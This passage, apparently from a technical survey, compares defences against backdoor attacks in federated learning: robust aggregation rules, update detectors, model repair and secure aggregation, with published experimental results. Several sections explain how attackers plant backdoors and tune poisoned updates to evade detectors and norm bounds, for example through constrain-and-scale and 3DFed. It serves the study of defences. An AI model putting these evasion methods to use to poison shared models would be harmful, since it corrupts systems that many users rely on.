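FoolsGold stopped 990 malicious clients from making a model classify 1s as 7s, even with only ten honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, because it identifies attackers by the similarity of their updates. Fung and colleagues leave scaled updates to other defences and recommend combining FoolsGold with a rule such as Multi-Krum.

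FoolsGold's reliance on differences between honest clients may be another weakness. Fung and colleagues reported attack success below 1% even when all clients had similar data. But *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) reports an ASR of 100% under FoolsGold in an IID test on Fashion-MNIST. Ozdayi and colleagues attribute this to honest clients with similar data sending similar updates, which leads FoolsGold to give all clients nearly the same weight.

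### Robust learning rate

The rule proposed by Ozdayi and colleagues, RLR, lets the clients vote on the direction in which each parameter should move. For parameter i, the server's learning rate is

- η if |Σ sgn(Δₖ,ᵢ)| ≥ θ
- −η otherwise

where the sum runs over the clients k, and sgn is 1 for a positive value and −1 for a negative one. With ten clients and θ = 4, a vote of seven to three is just enough for the server to apply the average. If the vote is six to four, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction. The idea is that attackers and honest clients disagree about the parameters that matter to the backdoor.

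RLR counts the signs of the clients' updates and ignores their size. In the five-client example, all updates are positive, so RLR would accept the mean of 2.83 when the attacker sends 10. Ozdayi and colleagues point out that a server can add norm clipping to limit large updates.

Ozdayi and colleagues give a range for the threshold θ from f + 1 to n − f, where f is the number of attackers and n is the total number of clients. With ten clients, one of them an attacker, the range is 2 to 9. A threshold of 9 is dangerous because if all nine honest clients agree and the attacker votes against them, the sum is only 8, and the server moves the parameter the wrong way.

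In the IID test on Fashion-MNIST, a tenth of the clients were malicious. The backdoor had an ASR of 100% under plain averaging and the median, but 0% under RLR, while main-task accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.9%. On CIFAR-10, with four attackers among 40 clients, RLR reduced ASR from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% of a clean model. RLR also slowed training, so Ozdayi and colleagues suggest switching it on only when the model is about to converge.

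### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argue that a server with nothing but the clients' updates has no sound basis for deciding whom to trust. In their method, the server collects a small clean dataset of its own, about 100 examples, and trains on it in every round. This gives a reference update g₀. The server then

1. gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score TSᵢ, which is the cosine similarity between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if that is negative;
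2. rescales gᵢ to the length of g₀;
3. averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

As a formula, the global update is

Σ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

Suppose the server's own update is (1, 0), an honest client sends (0.8, 0.6) and a malicious client sends (6, 8). The clients' trust scores are 0.8 and 0.6. The server shortens the malicious update to (0.6, 0.8), so its length gives it no advantage. But the attacker still has 43% of the weight, because its update points partly in the same direction as the server's. An attacker who trains on ordinary images as well as poisoned ones can expect a positive score.

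In tests with digits, FLTrust kept the model's error rate from rising above 4% with 60% of the clients malicious, but those attackers were trying to reduce accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. FLTrust needs clean data that resemble the clients' data. Dao and colleagues object that this requirement contradicts the privacy aims of federated learning. Cao and colleagues consider collecting the data affordable and mention that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset.

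The table compares what the rules assume.

| Rule | Malicious clients | Honest clients' data | Clean data at the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Fewer than half | Similar | None |
| Trimmed mean | At most k, with k < n/2 | Similar | None |
| RFA | Less than half the total weight | Identically distributed, for the proof | None |
| Krum | At most f, with 2f + 2 < n | Identically distributed, for the proof | None |
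| FoolsGold | Any number above one | Different | None |
| RLR | Fewer than θ | Similar enough to agree on directions | None |
| FLTrust | Any number | Similar to the server's data | About 100 examples |

### Why a guarantee of convergence allows a backdoor

Blanchard and colleagues call a rule resilient if, among other conditions, its average output F satisfies

F · g ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0

where g is the true gradient for the main task and α is an angle below 90 degrees. This ensures that training keeps improving the model on the main task. But suppose g is (1, 0) and the rule's average output is (1, 0.5). The product F · g is 1, so the condition holds, yet the second parameter moves by half a unit in every round. If the main task hardly depends on that parameter, an attacker can use it for a backdoor and the model will still converge.

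Krum's guarantee also requires the honest updates to be close together. For ten clients and one attacker, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length. Near convergence, the gradient is almost zero but random differences between clients remain, so the condition fails. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted near convergence last longest.

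For the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues proved that the error in the learned parameters is at most of the order of

a/√N + 1/√(Nm)

where a is the share of malicious clients, m the number of clients and N the number of examples each client holds. They also proved that no rule can do better on strongly convex problems, which have a single, well-defined minimum. Recruiting more clients shrinks the second term but not the first, so malicious clients always keep some influence.

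These rates leave out the number of parameters, d. If the only assumption about the honest updates is a limit on how much they vary in any one direction, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean is √d times the best achievable, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For the network that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, which has 2.7 million parameters, √d is about 1,640. The error can grow this way because small shifts in many parameters add up. In the five-client example, the attacker at 1.10 moved the mean by only 0.0125, but the same shift in each of a million parameters would produce a change of length 12.5.

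Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg exploited these rules' tolerance for small deviations early on in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). Their malicious clients shift many parameters slightly, keeping each value within the spread of the honest ones, which can plant backdoors as well as reduce accuracy. Zhao, Shi and colleagues write in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* that this attack has little effect when the server samples from many devices and so rarely selects the malicious ones. They designed a stronger attack that also stays within the region a rule accepts, but it lowers accuracy rather than planting backdoors.

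Bhagoji and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a model trained with Krum mislabel a chosen input while the model still converged and performed well on its main task. The malicious client, one of ten, used alternating minimisation, and Krum selected its update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker needed to boost its update only by a factor of 2, because Krum does not dilute the selected update by averaging it with others.

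The guarantees can also fail when honest clients disagree. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. If two attackers send −4 and −2, the median of all five values is −0.1, which comes from an honest client but moves the model in the wrong direction.

### BackFed's results

Dao and colleagues tested these rules, except FLTrust, against the scaled single-shot attack and the 300-round attack with a fixed patch. The last column gives main-task accuracy on FEMNIST after training without an attacker.

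| Server's rule | ASR, single-shot, CIFAR-10 | ASR, multi-shot, CIFAR-10 | ASR, multi-shot, FEMNIST | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% | 65.2% | 74.8% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 26.4% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 85.6% | 70.8% |
| RFA | 23.3% | 81.0% | 99.4% | 68.9% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 68.2% |
| FoolsGold | 100.0% | 86.5% | 98.3% | 10.2% |
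| RLR | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.2% | 27.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean stopped the scaled attack but not the patient one, while Krum did the reverse. The trimmed mean's results match what the five-client example suggests, since the rule removes extreme values but keeps those near the centre.

Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's failure to collusion. The scaled updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum treats them as central. Suppose five colluders all send 10 and four honest clients send the values from the example. If the server has set f to 3, Krum compares each update with its four nearest neighbours. Each colluder has four identical neighbours and a score of zero, so Krum selects 10. In the patient attack, an average of only one malicious client took part per round, and it usually had no colluders nearby.

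However, colluders who are far from the honest clients can win this way only if they make up about half of the round or more. With fewer colluders, each one has a larger number of distant updates among its neighbours than an honest client does. BackFed's attacker controlled ten clients on CIFAR-10 and the server normally sampled ten, so colluders could have been a majority. Dao and colleagues do not report how many honest updates the attack round included. A majority of colluders should also have defeated the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean's ASR of 0.8% could mean that it resisted the attack or that the attack damaged the whole model, and the published results do not include accuracy after the attack. On FEMNIST, Krum held the scaled attack's ASR to 0.6%.

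In the patient attack on CIFAR-10, ASR was higher under the trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold than under plain averaging. This may be because such rules give central values extra influence, or because the server took larger steps. Dao and colleagues set the server's learning rate to 0.1 only for methods that use one, so the server may have taken larger steps under some of the other rules. The backdoors also faded much sooner under these rules, after 20 to 70 clean rounds compared with 263 under plain averaging, as they do when the server's learning rate is higher.

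Under RLR on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate varied widely between rounds. It averaged only 11.3% at the end of the attack but reached 100% in at least one round. The backdoor's listed lifespan is 97 rounds, which makes sense only if the backdoor came back after the attack.

Krum did not stop the edge-case attack on FEMNIST, where the attack success rate (ASR) was 96.5%. Results for Multi-Krum, which discarded as many updates in each round as there were malicious ones, suggest why. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum discarded 83% of the fixed-patch updates and lowered ASR to 12.2%.

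On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum caught 26.3% of the fixed-patch updates but only 2.1% of the edge-case ones. About a tenth of the clients were malicious, so discarding updates at random would have caught roughly 10%. By Multi-Krum's measure, the edge-case updates were therefore more typical than most honest updates. The honest clients are different writers, so their updates probably vary widely.

### The cost to accuracy and to unusual clients

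All the rules in the table lowered main-task accuracy on FEMNIST even without an attacker, and the median lowered it by more than 20 percentage points. A likely reason is that few of the sampled writers have many examples of a given letter. If five clients submit updates of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3 for a parameter, the mean is 1 but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing from the two clients that have the relevant data.

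Krum uses only one client's update per round. RLR lost 47 points, probably because updates from writers with different data often move a parameter in different directions, and the server then reverses the change to that parameter. FoolsGold's accuracy of 10.2% makes it useless in this setting.

Much of this harm falls on clients with unusual data. When Fung and colleagues gave each honest client images of only one digit, the honest updates differed more from each other than the malicious ones did, and Multi-Krum removed honest clients. Multi-Krum was set to the exact number of attackers, so a poor estimate did not cause this. In the edge-case experiments, Krum also removed honest clients that had correctly labeled images of Southwest aircraft. Losing such labels helps an attacker who uses rare inputs.

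### An adaptive rule from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, address two weaknesses of filters that compare updates: fixed settings and reliance on a single client's update as the reference point. Their server first normalises the updates, then raises the absolute value of each coordinate to a power φ and keeps its sign. With φ = 2, for example, coordinates of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, so the larger one stands out more. The server chooses φ anew in each round by

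φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) · exp(−k · D)

where D measures how much the updates differ in direction and k is a positive constant. When the updates are very similar, which might mean that an attacker is imitating honest clients, φ is close to its maximum. When they differ widely, φ is closer to 1, so that the server does not penalise honest clients for having unusual data.

The server finds the group of clients whose updates are most similar to each other, averages those updates and excludes any client's update that differs too much from the average. Hu and colleagues report lower attack success and higher main-task accuracy than with existing defences.

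The method assumes that most of the sampled clients are honest. It also treats similarity between updates as a sign of honesty, whereas FoolsGold treats it as a sign of collusion. If honest clients have very different data, a few colluders who send nearly identical updates could form the most similar group and become the reference point, unless the server requires the group to be larger than the number of colluders.

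## Detecting malicious updates and repairing the model

A detector decides whether to accept each update, whereas a robust aggregation rule limits the influence of outliers. Rejecting a malicious update removes its influence completely, but a detector can also reject honest updates and so discard data that the model may need. Detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use, such as the direction of an update, the behaviour of the submitted model or a client's record over several rounds.

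### Comparing the directions of updates

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined a detector with the clipping and noise of earlier defences. In each round, the server

1. computes the cosine distance between every two submissions, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles;
2. uses the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN to find a dense cluster containing more than half of the clients, and rejects everything outside it;
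3. takes the median length S of all the updates, including the rejected ones, and shortens any longer accepted update to S;
4. averages the accepted updates and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to S.

Some older detectors sorted the updates into two groups and rejected the smaller one. An attacker could defeat them by having a few clients send random models. The random models then formed one group, and the backdoored models were grouped with the honest ones. FLAME rejects everything outside the majority cluster, so it still works when attackers form extra groups, as long as most clients are honest.

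Filtering and clipping also reduce how much noise the server must add to remove a backdoor. In a test on network traffic from household devices, 40 of 100 clients were malicious. Noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at a standard deviation of 0.10, which lowered main-task accuracy to 54.2%. When the server first filtered the updates by clustering and clipped the rest, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 100%.

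On CIFAR-10, FLAME reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of an edge-case attack from 42.8% to 4.0%, but main-task accuracy also fell, from 84.3% to 79.3%. Nguyen and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the clustering filter. Of the 200 clients, 80 were malicious, and each poisoned a different share of its data, between 5% and 20%, to fill the gap between honest and malicious models. About two thirds of the models the filter accepted were malicious. With the filter alone, ASR was 100%, but adding clipping and noise reduced it to 0%.

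Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, argue that small malicious changes among millions of parameters may not show in an update's overall direction. Their method, AlignIns, gives each update two scores. The first is its cosine similarity to the current global model. For the second, the server finds the majority sign across clients' updates for each parameter, then computes the share of signs that match the majority among the 30% of parameters the update changes most. In a model with ten parameters, the server would check three, and two matches would give a score of 0.67.

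In AlignIns, the server rejects an update if either score is more than one standard deviation from the median, and clips the remaining updates to their median length. Even without an attack, the server would reject more than half of the honest updates if their scores were independent and normally distributed. Yet on IID CIFAR-10 data, main-task accuracy without an attack was 88.6%, compared with 89.5% under plain averaging. Losing many updates probably does little harm when all clients hold similar data. Across three attacks, AlignIns reduced the average ASR from 61.7% to 2.2%.

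### Inspecting models, records and planted tasks

DeepSight examines what a submitted model has learned. The server gives the same random inputs to the submitted model and the global model and compares their outputs. It also uses the changes in the model's last layer to estimate how varied the client's training labels were, and marks the model as suspicious if the client trained heavily on a single label. The server then groups similar models and rejects any group with too many suspicious ones.

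FLDetector checks whether a client behaves consistently from round to round. If gᵢ is the gradient that client i reports, the server predicts the next one as

gᵢ(t−1) + H · (G(t) − G(t−1))

where H is an estimate of how the gradient changes as the parameters move. For example, suppose that a model has one parameter and H is 2. If a client last reported a gradient of 0.50 and the global parameter then fell by 0.10, the server expects 0.30. A client that reports −0.40 misses the prediction by 0.70. The server averages these errors over several rounds and looks for a separate group of clients with large ones. The method needs clients that return regularly, so it is poorly suited to phones that take part only once.

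Before each round of BackdoorIndicator, the server briefly trains the global model to give chosen labels to images unrelated to the main task, then sends the model to the clients. Honest training tends to erase these labels, while training a backdoor tends to preserve them, especially if the backdoor has the same target label. The server therefore rejects any returned model that still gives the chosen labels to too many of those images. The idea resembles Dai and Li's finding that images with the attacker's target label help to keep a backdoor in place.

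### BackFed's detection results

Dao and colleagues tested all of these detectors except AlignIns over BackFed's usual 300 attack rounds on CIFAR-10 and over 100 rounds on FEMNIST. They also tested Multi-Krum and RFLBAT, which reduces the updates to a few dimensions before clustering them. The table shows results for the fixed-patch attack. "Caught" is the share of malicious updates that the detector rejected, and "precision" is the share of its rejections that were correct. Both measures cover only rounds with at least one malicious client.

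| Detector | Caught, CIFAR-10 | Precision, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Caught, FEMNIST | Precision, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 13.5% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 68.2% | 93.7% | 58.1% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 26.3% | 39.0% | 23.5% | 18.1% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 40.0% | 51.9% | 21.4% | 10.6% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 10.7% | 81.6% | 42.7% | 29.5% |
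| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 26.3% | 26.3% |

Detection errors explain why three of the detectors left ASR on CIFAR-10 higher than the 58.2% under plain averaging. FLAME, for example, rejected 47% of the honest updates but only 11.5% of the malicious ones. About 15% of the sampled clients in these rounds were malicious, so these rates imply that FLAME rejected roughly four of every ten updates and raised the malicious share of the accepted updates to about 23%.

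As in the A3FL test, BackdoorIndicator rejected nearly all the honest updates. It also rejected two thirds of the malicious ones, but roughly 70% of the few updates it accepted in these rounds were malicious. A detector that rejects most malicious updates can still strengthen the attack if it rejects a larger share of the honest ones.

Multi-Krum did best on CIFAR-10, but it was given the exact number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server would have to estimate. It rejected that many updates, so its two percentages are always equal.

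In tests by Dao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, FLDetector had the same precision and caught the same share of malicious clients under all five attacks, so its decisions probably had little to do with the attacks. It could have produced these figures by flagging the same five of the 100 clients each time, two of whom happened to be among the ten malicious ones. Five clients chosen at random would include at least two malicious ones about one time in 13. On FEMNIST, FLDetector's precision was close to the 10% expected from random rejections.

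DeepSight improved most from CIFAR-10 to FEMNIST, possibly because many honest clients in the CIFAR-10 test held mainly a few classes, which makes them look like clients training on one target label. FEMNIST has 62 classes, so a malicious client that gives a third of its examples the same label may stand out more. In FEMNIST rounds without an attacker, DeepSight still rejected 25.6% of the updates and FLAME rejected 39.3%. Main-task accuracy was 73.7% with DeepSight and 72.6% with FLAME, compared with 74.8% under plain averaging.

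### Why unusual clients look malicious

A client whose photos are mostly of birds and a client that has relabelled striped cars as birds both send updates that make the model more likely to predict "bird". The server receives only the updates, and these two may differ from the majority in similar ways.

Testing each submitted model's accuracy does not reliably identify malicious ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model that was already 91% accurate for another 100 rounds. In those rounds, 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model with only 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, though none did so every time. A server that rejected such models would have excluded many honest contributions.

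Xu and colleagues measured how non-IID data affects each part of AlignIns. They tested a pixel-pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10, with four of the 20 clients malicious. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Checks used | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Direction only | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Signs and direction | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Signs, direction and clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

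Either check alone was enough when clients had similar data, but the two together failed on non-IID data. Clipping made the largest difference there. Because the server clips updates only after choosing which to accept, malicious updates must have passed both checks in at least some rounds, and clipping limited the damage they did.

FLAME's filter had the same difficulty. In a test near convergence, it no longer identified the malicious models when the clients' data were very uneven. The attack success rate stayed at 0% because the server added more noise, but this lowered main-task accuracy from 91.9% to 91.0%. In both methods, the parts that limit every update protected the model after the detector failed.

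### Attacks that optimise against the detector

An attacker who knows the detector can train a model to pass it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method, constrain-and-scale, minimises

α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

where L_class is the model's error on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, and L_ano is the detector's anomaly score. With α = 1, the attacker ignores the detector. A lower α makes the model less conspicuous but gives less weight to learning the backdoor. After training, the attacker scales up the update as in model replacement.

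In one test, the detector measured the cosine similarity between each submitted model and the global model, so the attacker used 1 minus this similarity as the penalty L_ano. Constrain-and-scale kept the similarity high and achieved a higher ASR than train-and-scale, which trains without the penalty. Train-and-scale worked better against detectors that check only an update's length, because unrestricted training puts more of the permitted length into the parameters that matter most for the backdoor.

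Several malicious clients can also divide the update among themselves. With five malicious clients among the 100 in a round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 50% on word prediction with updates of ordinary length. Comparing the updates' directions would not have exposed a lone attacker either, because honest updates were almost at right angles to each other and the attacker's update was almost at right angles to them.

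FLAME reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of constrain-and-scale from 81.9% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 0% on Reddit. But Nguyen and colleagues used the attack's original settings, so its L_ano term did not account for FLAME's clustering. Their later test, which varied the poisoning share, shows that a simple adjustment was enough to get past the filter. An attacker who optimised against the clustering, clipping and noise together would be a harder test.

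To avoid detection, malicious clients in 3DFed, an attack published in 2023, constrain their training, add noise to disguise their updates and submit decoy models to mislead the server's detector. The attacker also plants an indicator, a small change that shows whether the server accepted an update. According to Hu and colleagues, the attacker checks the indicator in the next global model and adjusts the strength of the attack accordingly, without needing to know the detector's settings. However, Dao and colleagues found a mistake in the version of DeepSight in 3DFed's published code that made it much worse at detecting malicious updates, so 3DFed's reported success against DeepSight is unreliable.

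### Two defences from 2026

FAROS, an adaptive filter by Hu and colleagues that builds on an earlier filter called Scope, did well against three established attacks. The server sampled 20 of 200 clients per round, and the data were non-IID. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | Scope | FAROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 65.2% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
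| Constrain-and-scale | 13.9% | 26.8% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Edge-case with projection | 63.7% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 2.7% |

Main-task accuracy under FAROS was 85.1% to 86.3%. The advantage over Scope is small and somewhat uncertain, because the text gives FAROS's attack success rate in the edge-case test as 4.67% instead of 2.67%. Constrain-and-scale was also a weak test on CIFAR-10, since its attack success rate was only 13.9% without a defence.

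Hu and colleagues did not test FAROS against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might try to influence the group of similar updates that the server uses as a reference point, or the measure of spread that determines how strongly the server magnifies differences.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* presents FedBBA, a defence that models an attacker who responds to it. The server uses projection pursuit analysis (PPA) to find directions in which a few updates lie far from the rest. It combines the resulting anomaly score with a reputation score based on the client's past behaviour, and gives suspicious clients less weight in the average.

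The researchers treat the choice of defence as a game. The server chooses how strictly to penalise anomalies, λ, and the attacker chooses what share of its data to poison. If R is the client's reputation and θ is the anomaly score of a client with no poisoned data, the attacker's best share is

(R + θ) / (2λ)

up to a maximum of 1. With R = 0.6, θ = 0.4 and λ = 1, the attacker would poison half of its data. Poisoning more would strengthen the backdoor in its own model but cost the client too much weight.

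In the experiments, the server sampled 40 of 300 clients per round, and up to 30% of those were malicious. The task was to recognise traffic signs from Germany or Belgium. After 100 rounds, the attack success rate (ASR) against FedBBA was between 1.1% and 11.0% across three types of backdoor, compared with 24% to 76% against two other defences and 100% against plain averaging. Main-task accuracy was about 95% to 98%. In a separate tuning experiment on the German signs, ASR was 16% with the settings the researchers recommend.

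This attacker knew the defence but could respond only by changing the share of poisoned data. The game assumes that a client's anomaly score worsens in direct proportion to that share. An attacker using constrain-and-scale would instead try to train an update that contains the backdoor but has an ordinary score.

### Repairing the model after training

If a malicious update gets past the detector, the server can try to remove the backdoor from the finished model. Fine-pruning is based on the assumption that the backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary inputs barely activate. The server runs clean examples through the model, removes the neurons that respond least and briefly retrains the rest. Pruning can also remove neurons needed for rare but legitimate inputs, and Hu and colleagues note that repair methods often reduce main-task accuracy.

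Fine-pruning also requires clean data, which the server may not have. Wu and colleagues instead had the clients rank the neurons by activity, and the server combined the rankings. This keeps the clients' data private, but a malicious client can falsely report that the backdoor's neurons are important.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, the server searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that class is probably the attacker's target. The server then adds the reconstructed patch to clean images and retrains the model to give them their correct labels. In the split-trigger experiments of Lian and colleagues, this repair lowered main-task accuracy as well as the attack success rate (ASR).

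The search requires a separate optimisation for each class and works only if the trigger resembles a small patch. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it therefore does not suit their word-prediction backdoors, where the model chooses among 50,000 words and the trigger is an ordinary phrase. They also cite evidence that attackers who know about such defences can evade them.

If the server identifies a malicious client, it can try to unlearn that client's contributions. The simplest way is to subtract them from the global model, but this can overcorrect if later training has already reversed part of the attack. For example, if an attack raised a parameter from 1.00 to 1.20 and honest clients have since brought it back to 1.05, subtracting the attacker's 0.20 would give 0.85, which is further from the original value than 1.05. The server can repair some of the damage by training the altered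 model to match the outputs of the model from before the subtraction on clean inputs. Because these inputs do not contain the trigger, this training is unlikely to transfer the backdoor.

Returning to a model saved before the attacker's first update and retraining without that client is more reliable than subtracting the attacker's updates from the current model. However, it takes as much computation as all the training since then, and the other clients must still be available. Subtraction needs less computation, but the server must have stored each client's updates. For a network with 2.7 million parameters, stored as four-byte numbers, ten updates per round over 2,000 rounds would take about 216 gigabytes. The stored updates could also reveal information about the clients' private data.

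## Secure aggregation, when the server cannot see individual updates

Clipping, robust aggregation and most detectors require the server to read each client's update. But an update can reveal private data, sometimes individual words a user has typed. Secure aggregation therefore gives the server only the sum of the updates. The server can still run FedAvg with this sum, but it can no longer run most of these defences in their usual form.

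### Masks that cancel in the sum

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol in which every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The updates consist of whole numbers, and all arithmetic is modulo a fixed number R, so results wrap around to 0 when they reach R.

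Suppose R is 100, the model has one parameter, and three clients have updates of 5, 8 and 3. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 75, and clients 2 and 3 share 26.

| Client | Update | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 40 + 75 = 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 − 40 + 26 = −6 | 94 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 − 75 − 26 = −98 | 2 |

The server adds 20, 94 and 2 to get 116, which wraps around to 16. This is the sum of the three updates, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing else, since any three updates that add up to 16 could have produced the same three numbers.

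Each parameter of a real model needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging millions of random numbers, each pair of clients agrees on a short secret seed, and both expand it into the same list of masks.

### When clients drop out

Phones often lose their connection in the middle of a round. If client 3 drops out before sending its number, the server gets 20 + 94 = 114, or 14 modulo 100, although the remaining updates add up to 13. The total is wrong because it still includes the masks 75 and 26, which client 3 would have subtracted.

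Each client therefore splits its secret key into shares in advance and gives one to every other client. Any t shares are enough to reconstruct the key, while fewer than t reveal nothing about it. With t = 2, clients 1 and 2 can give the server their shares of client 3's key. The server then recomputes the two leftover masks and subtracts them.

This creates a new risk if client 3 was only slow. Once the server knows client 3's masks, it can recover the update from the late message: 2 + 75 + 26 = 103, or 3 modulo 100. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask and shares its seed in the same way. The server may ask for shares of a client's key if the client dropped out, or shares of its private seed if its update arrived. Honest clients never hand over both for the same client.

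If t is more than two thirds of the number of clients, updates stay private even when the server deviates from the protocol and colludes with just under a third of the clients. This stronger guarantee also requires clients to sign their messages, so that the server cannot invent extra clients.

With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values per update, the protocol makes each client transfer 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Dropouts also slow the server. In a prototype with 1,000 clients and 100,000 values, the server's computing time rose from about five seconds with no dropouts to almost seven minutes when 30% of the clients dropped out.

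### What the sum hides

The protocol keeps updates private but does not check that clients computed them honestly. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious client can submit any values. They expected the server to notice an obviously damaged result and repeat the round with other clients, but considered smaller changes, such as a client doubling its values, hard to detect.

Suppose client 3 in the example multiplies its update by ten, as in model replacement. It sends 30 − 75 − 26 = −71, or 29, and the server's total becomes 43. The server cannot tell whether one client submitted 30 or all three submitted about 14, so it cannot clip the large update or trace a backdoor it later discovers to client 3. It also cannot compute a median or run Krum, because it cannot recover the individual updates from the sum. RFA can still run, but the server has to trust clients to weight their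 own updates correctly.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation makes their attack easier because the server can neither detect unusual updates nor trace them. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server may have no validation data for testing the resulting model.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that detectors would not have stopped their attack even if the server could see individual updates. If so, the defender loses less to secure aggregation than it first appears. The BackFed results partly support this, since most of the detectors missed most of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10 even with full access. Losing norm clipping matters more, because clipping works well against scaled updates.

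The server can still use defences that need only the sum of the updates or the global model. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) mentions CRFL's clipping and noise, voting among models trained by different groups of clients, and SparseFed, in which the server applies only the largest coordinates of the combined update.

### Proving that an update is short

Another approach is to enforce a norm bound without revealing the updates. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The client

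1. sends a commitment to each value in its update, which hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later;
2. proves that every value lies within a permitted range;
3. commits to the squares of the values and proves that their sum is below the square of the length limit B.

The server can add the commitments together without opening them, and it recovers only the total. Step 2 is necessary because the arithmetic wraps around. With R = 100, the square of 30 is 900, which wraps around to 0. Without a limit on individual values, a client could therefore submit 30 and prove that its update had length zero.

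The server can choose B by asking clients to report the lengths of their updates and taking 1.5 times the median. Lycklama and colleagues consider the resulting loss of privacy marginal. Clients don't have to prove that their reports are correct, because the median is hard to manipulate as long as most clients are honest.

The proofs greatly increase upload size and computing time. For 262,000 parameters, each client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of an unprotected update. Creating the proofs took 157 seconds on a powerful machine and 514 seconds on a weaker one, and the server needed about 20 seconds to check each client.

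RoFL can also limit the size of each value without separately limiting the length of the update. In this version, the server can ask for proofs on only a random sample of the parameters, which it chooses after the client has committed to all of them. This reduced the time to create the proofs from 154 seconds to 9. But Lycklama and colleagues assume that a successful attack must exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of the parameters. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, object to a similar shortcut in another system, because a client could corrupt a model by making a large change to one or a few values. If the server checked 1% of the parameters, it would miss a single oversized value 99% of the time.

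### Backdoors under a proved bound

Requiring clients to prove that their updates stay within a norm bound has the same effect as norm clipping, except that honest clients shorten their own updates and the server rejects any update without a valid proof. It therefore has the same limits and does little against data poisoning spread over many rounds.

Lycklama and colleagues tested how much the attacker's choice of inputs matters. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, with 30 taking part per round, and CIFAR-10 images from 100 clients, with 40 per round. The common targets were ordinary sevens, which the attacker labelled as ones, and green cars, labelled as birds. The rare targets were European-style sevens and Southwest Airlines aircraft, as in the edge-case attack. The table gives attack success when the server enforced a suitable bound.

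| Attack | Common inputs | Rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious client in one round | Failed | Failed |
| One malicious client in every round | Below 10% throughout | Reached 50% after 75 rounds (digits) or 500 (CIFAR-10) |

A larger group of attackers can overcome the bound even on common inputs, because they can divide a scaled update among themselves. On digits, the attack almost always failed with two malicious clients out of 30, but its success rate was above 50% with eight. On CIFAR-10, the success rate passed 50% when half the clients in each round were malicious.

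An attacker does not have to find naturally rare inputs, because adding a pixel pattern to a common input in effect makes it rare. When Lycklama and colleagues did this to common images, the attack's success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on CIFAR-10.

Lycklama and colleagues still consider the bound worthwhile, because it stops an attacker who controls one phone and takes part once. To take part regularly, an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients, which they say could mean hundreds of thousands of devices. This argument does not apply to cross-silo training, where the same few members take part in every round.

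### Removing invalid updates at a lower cost

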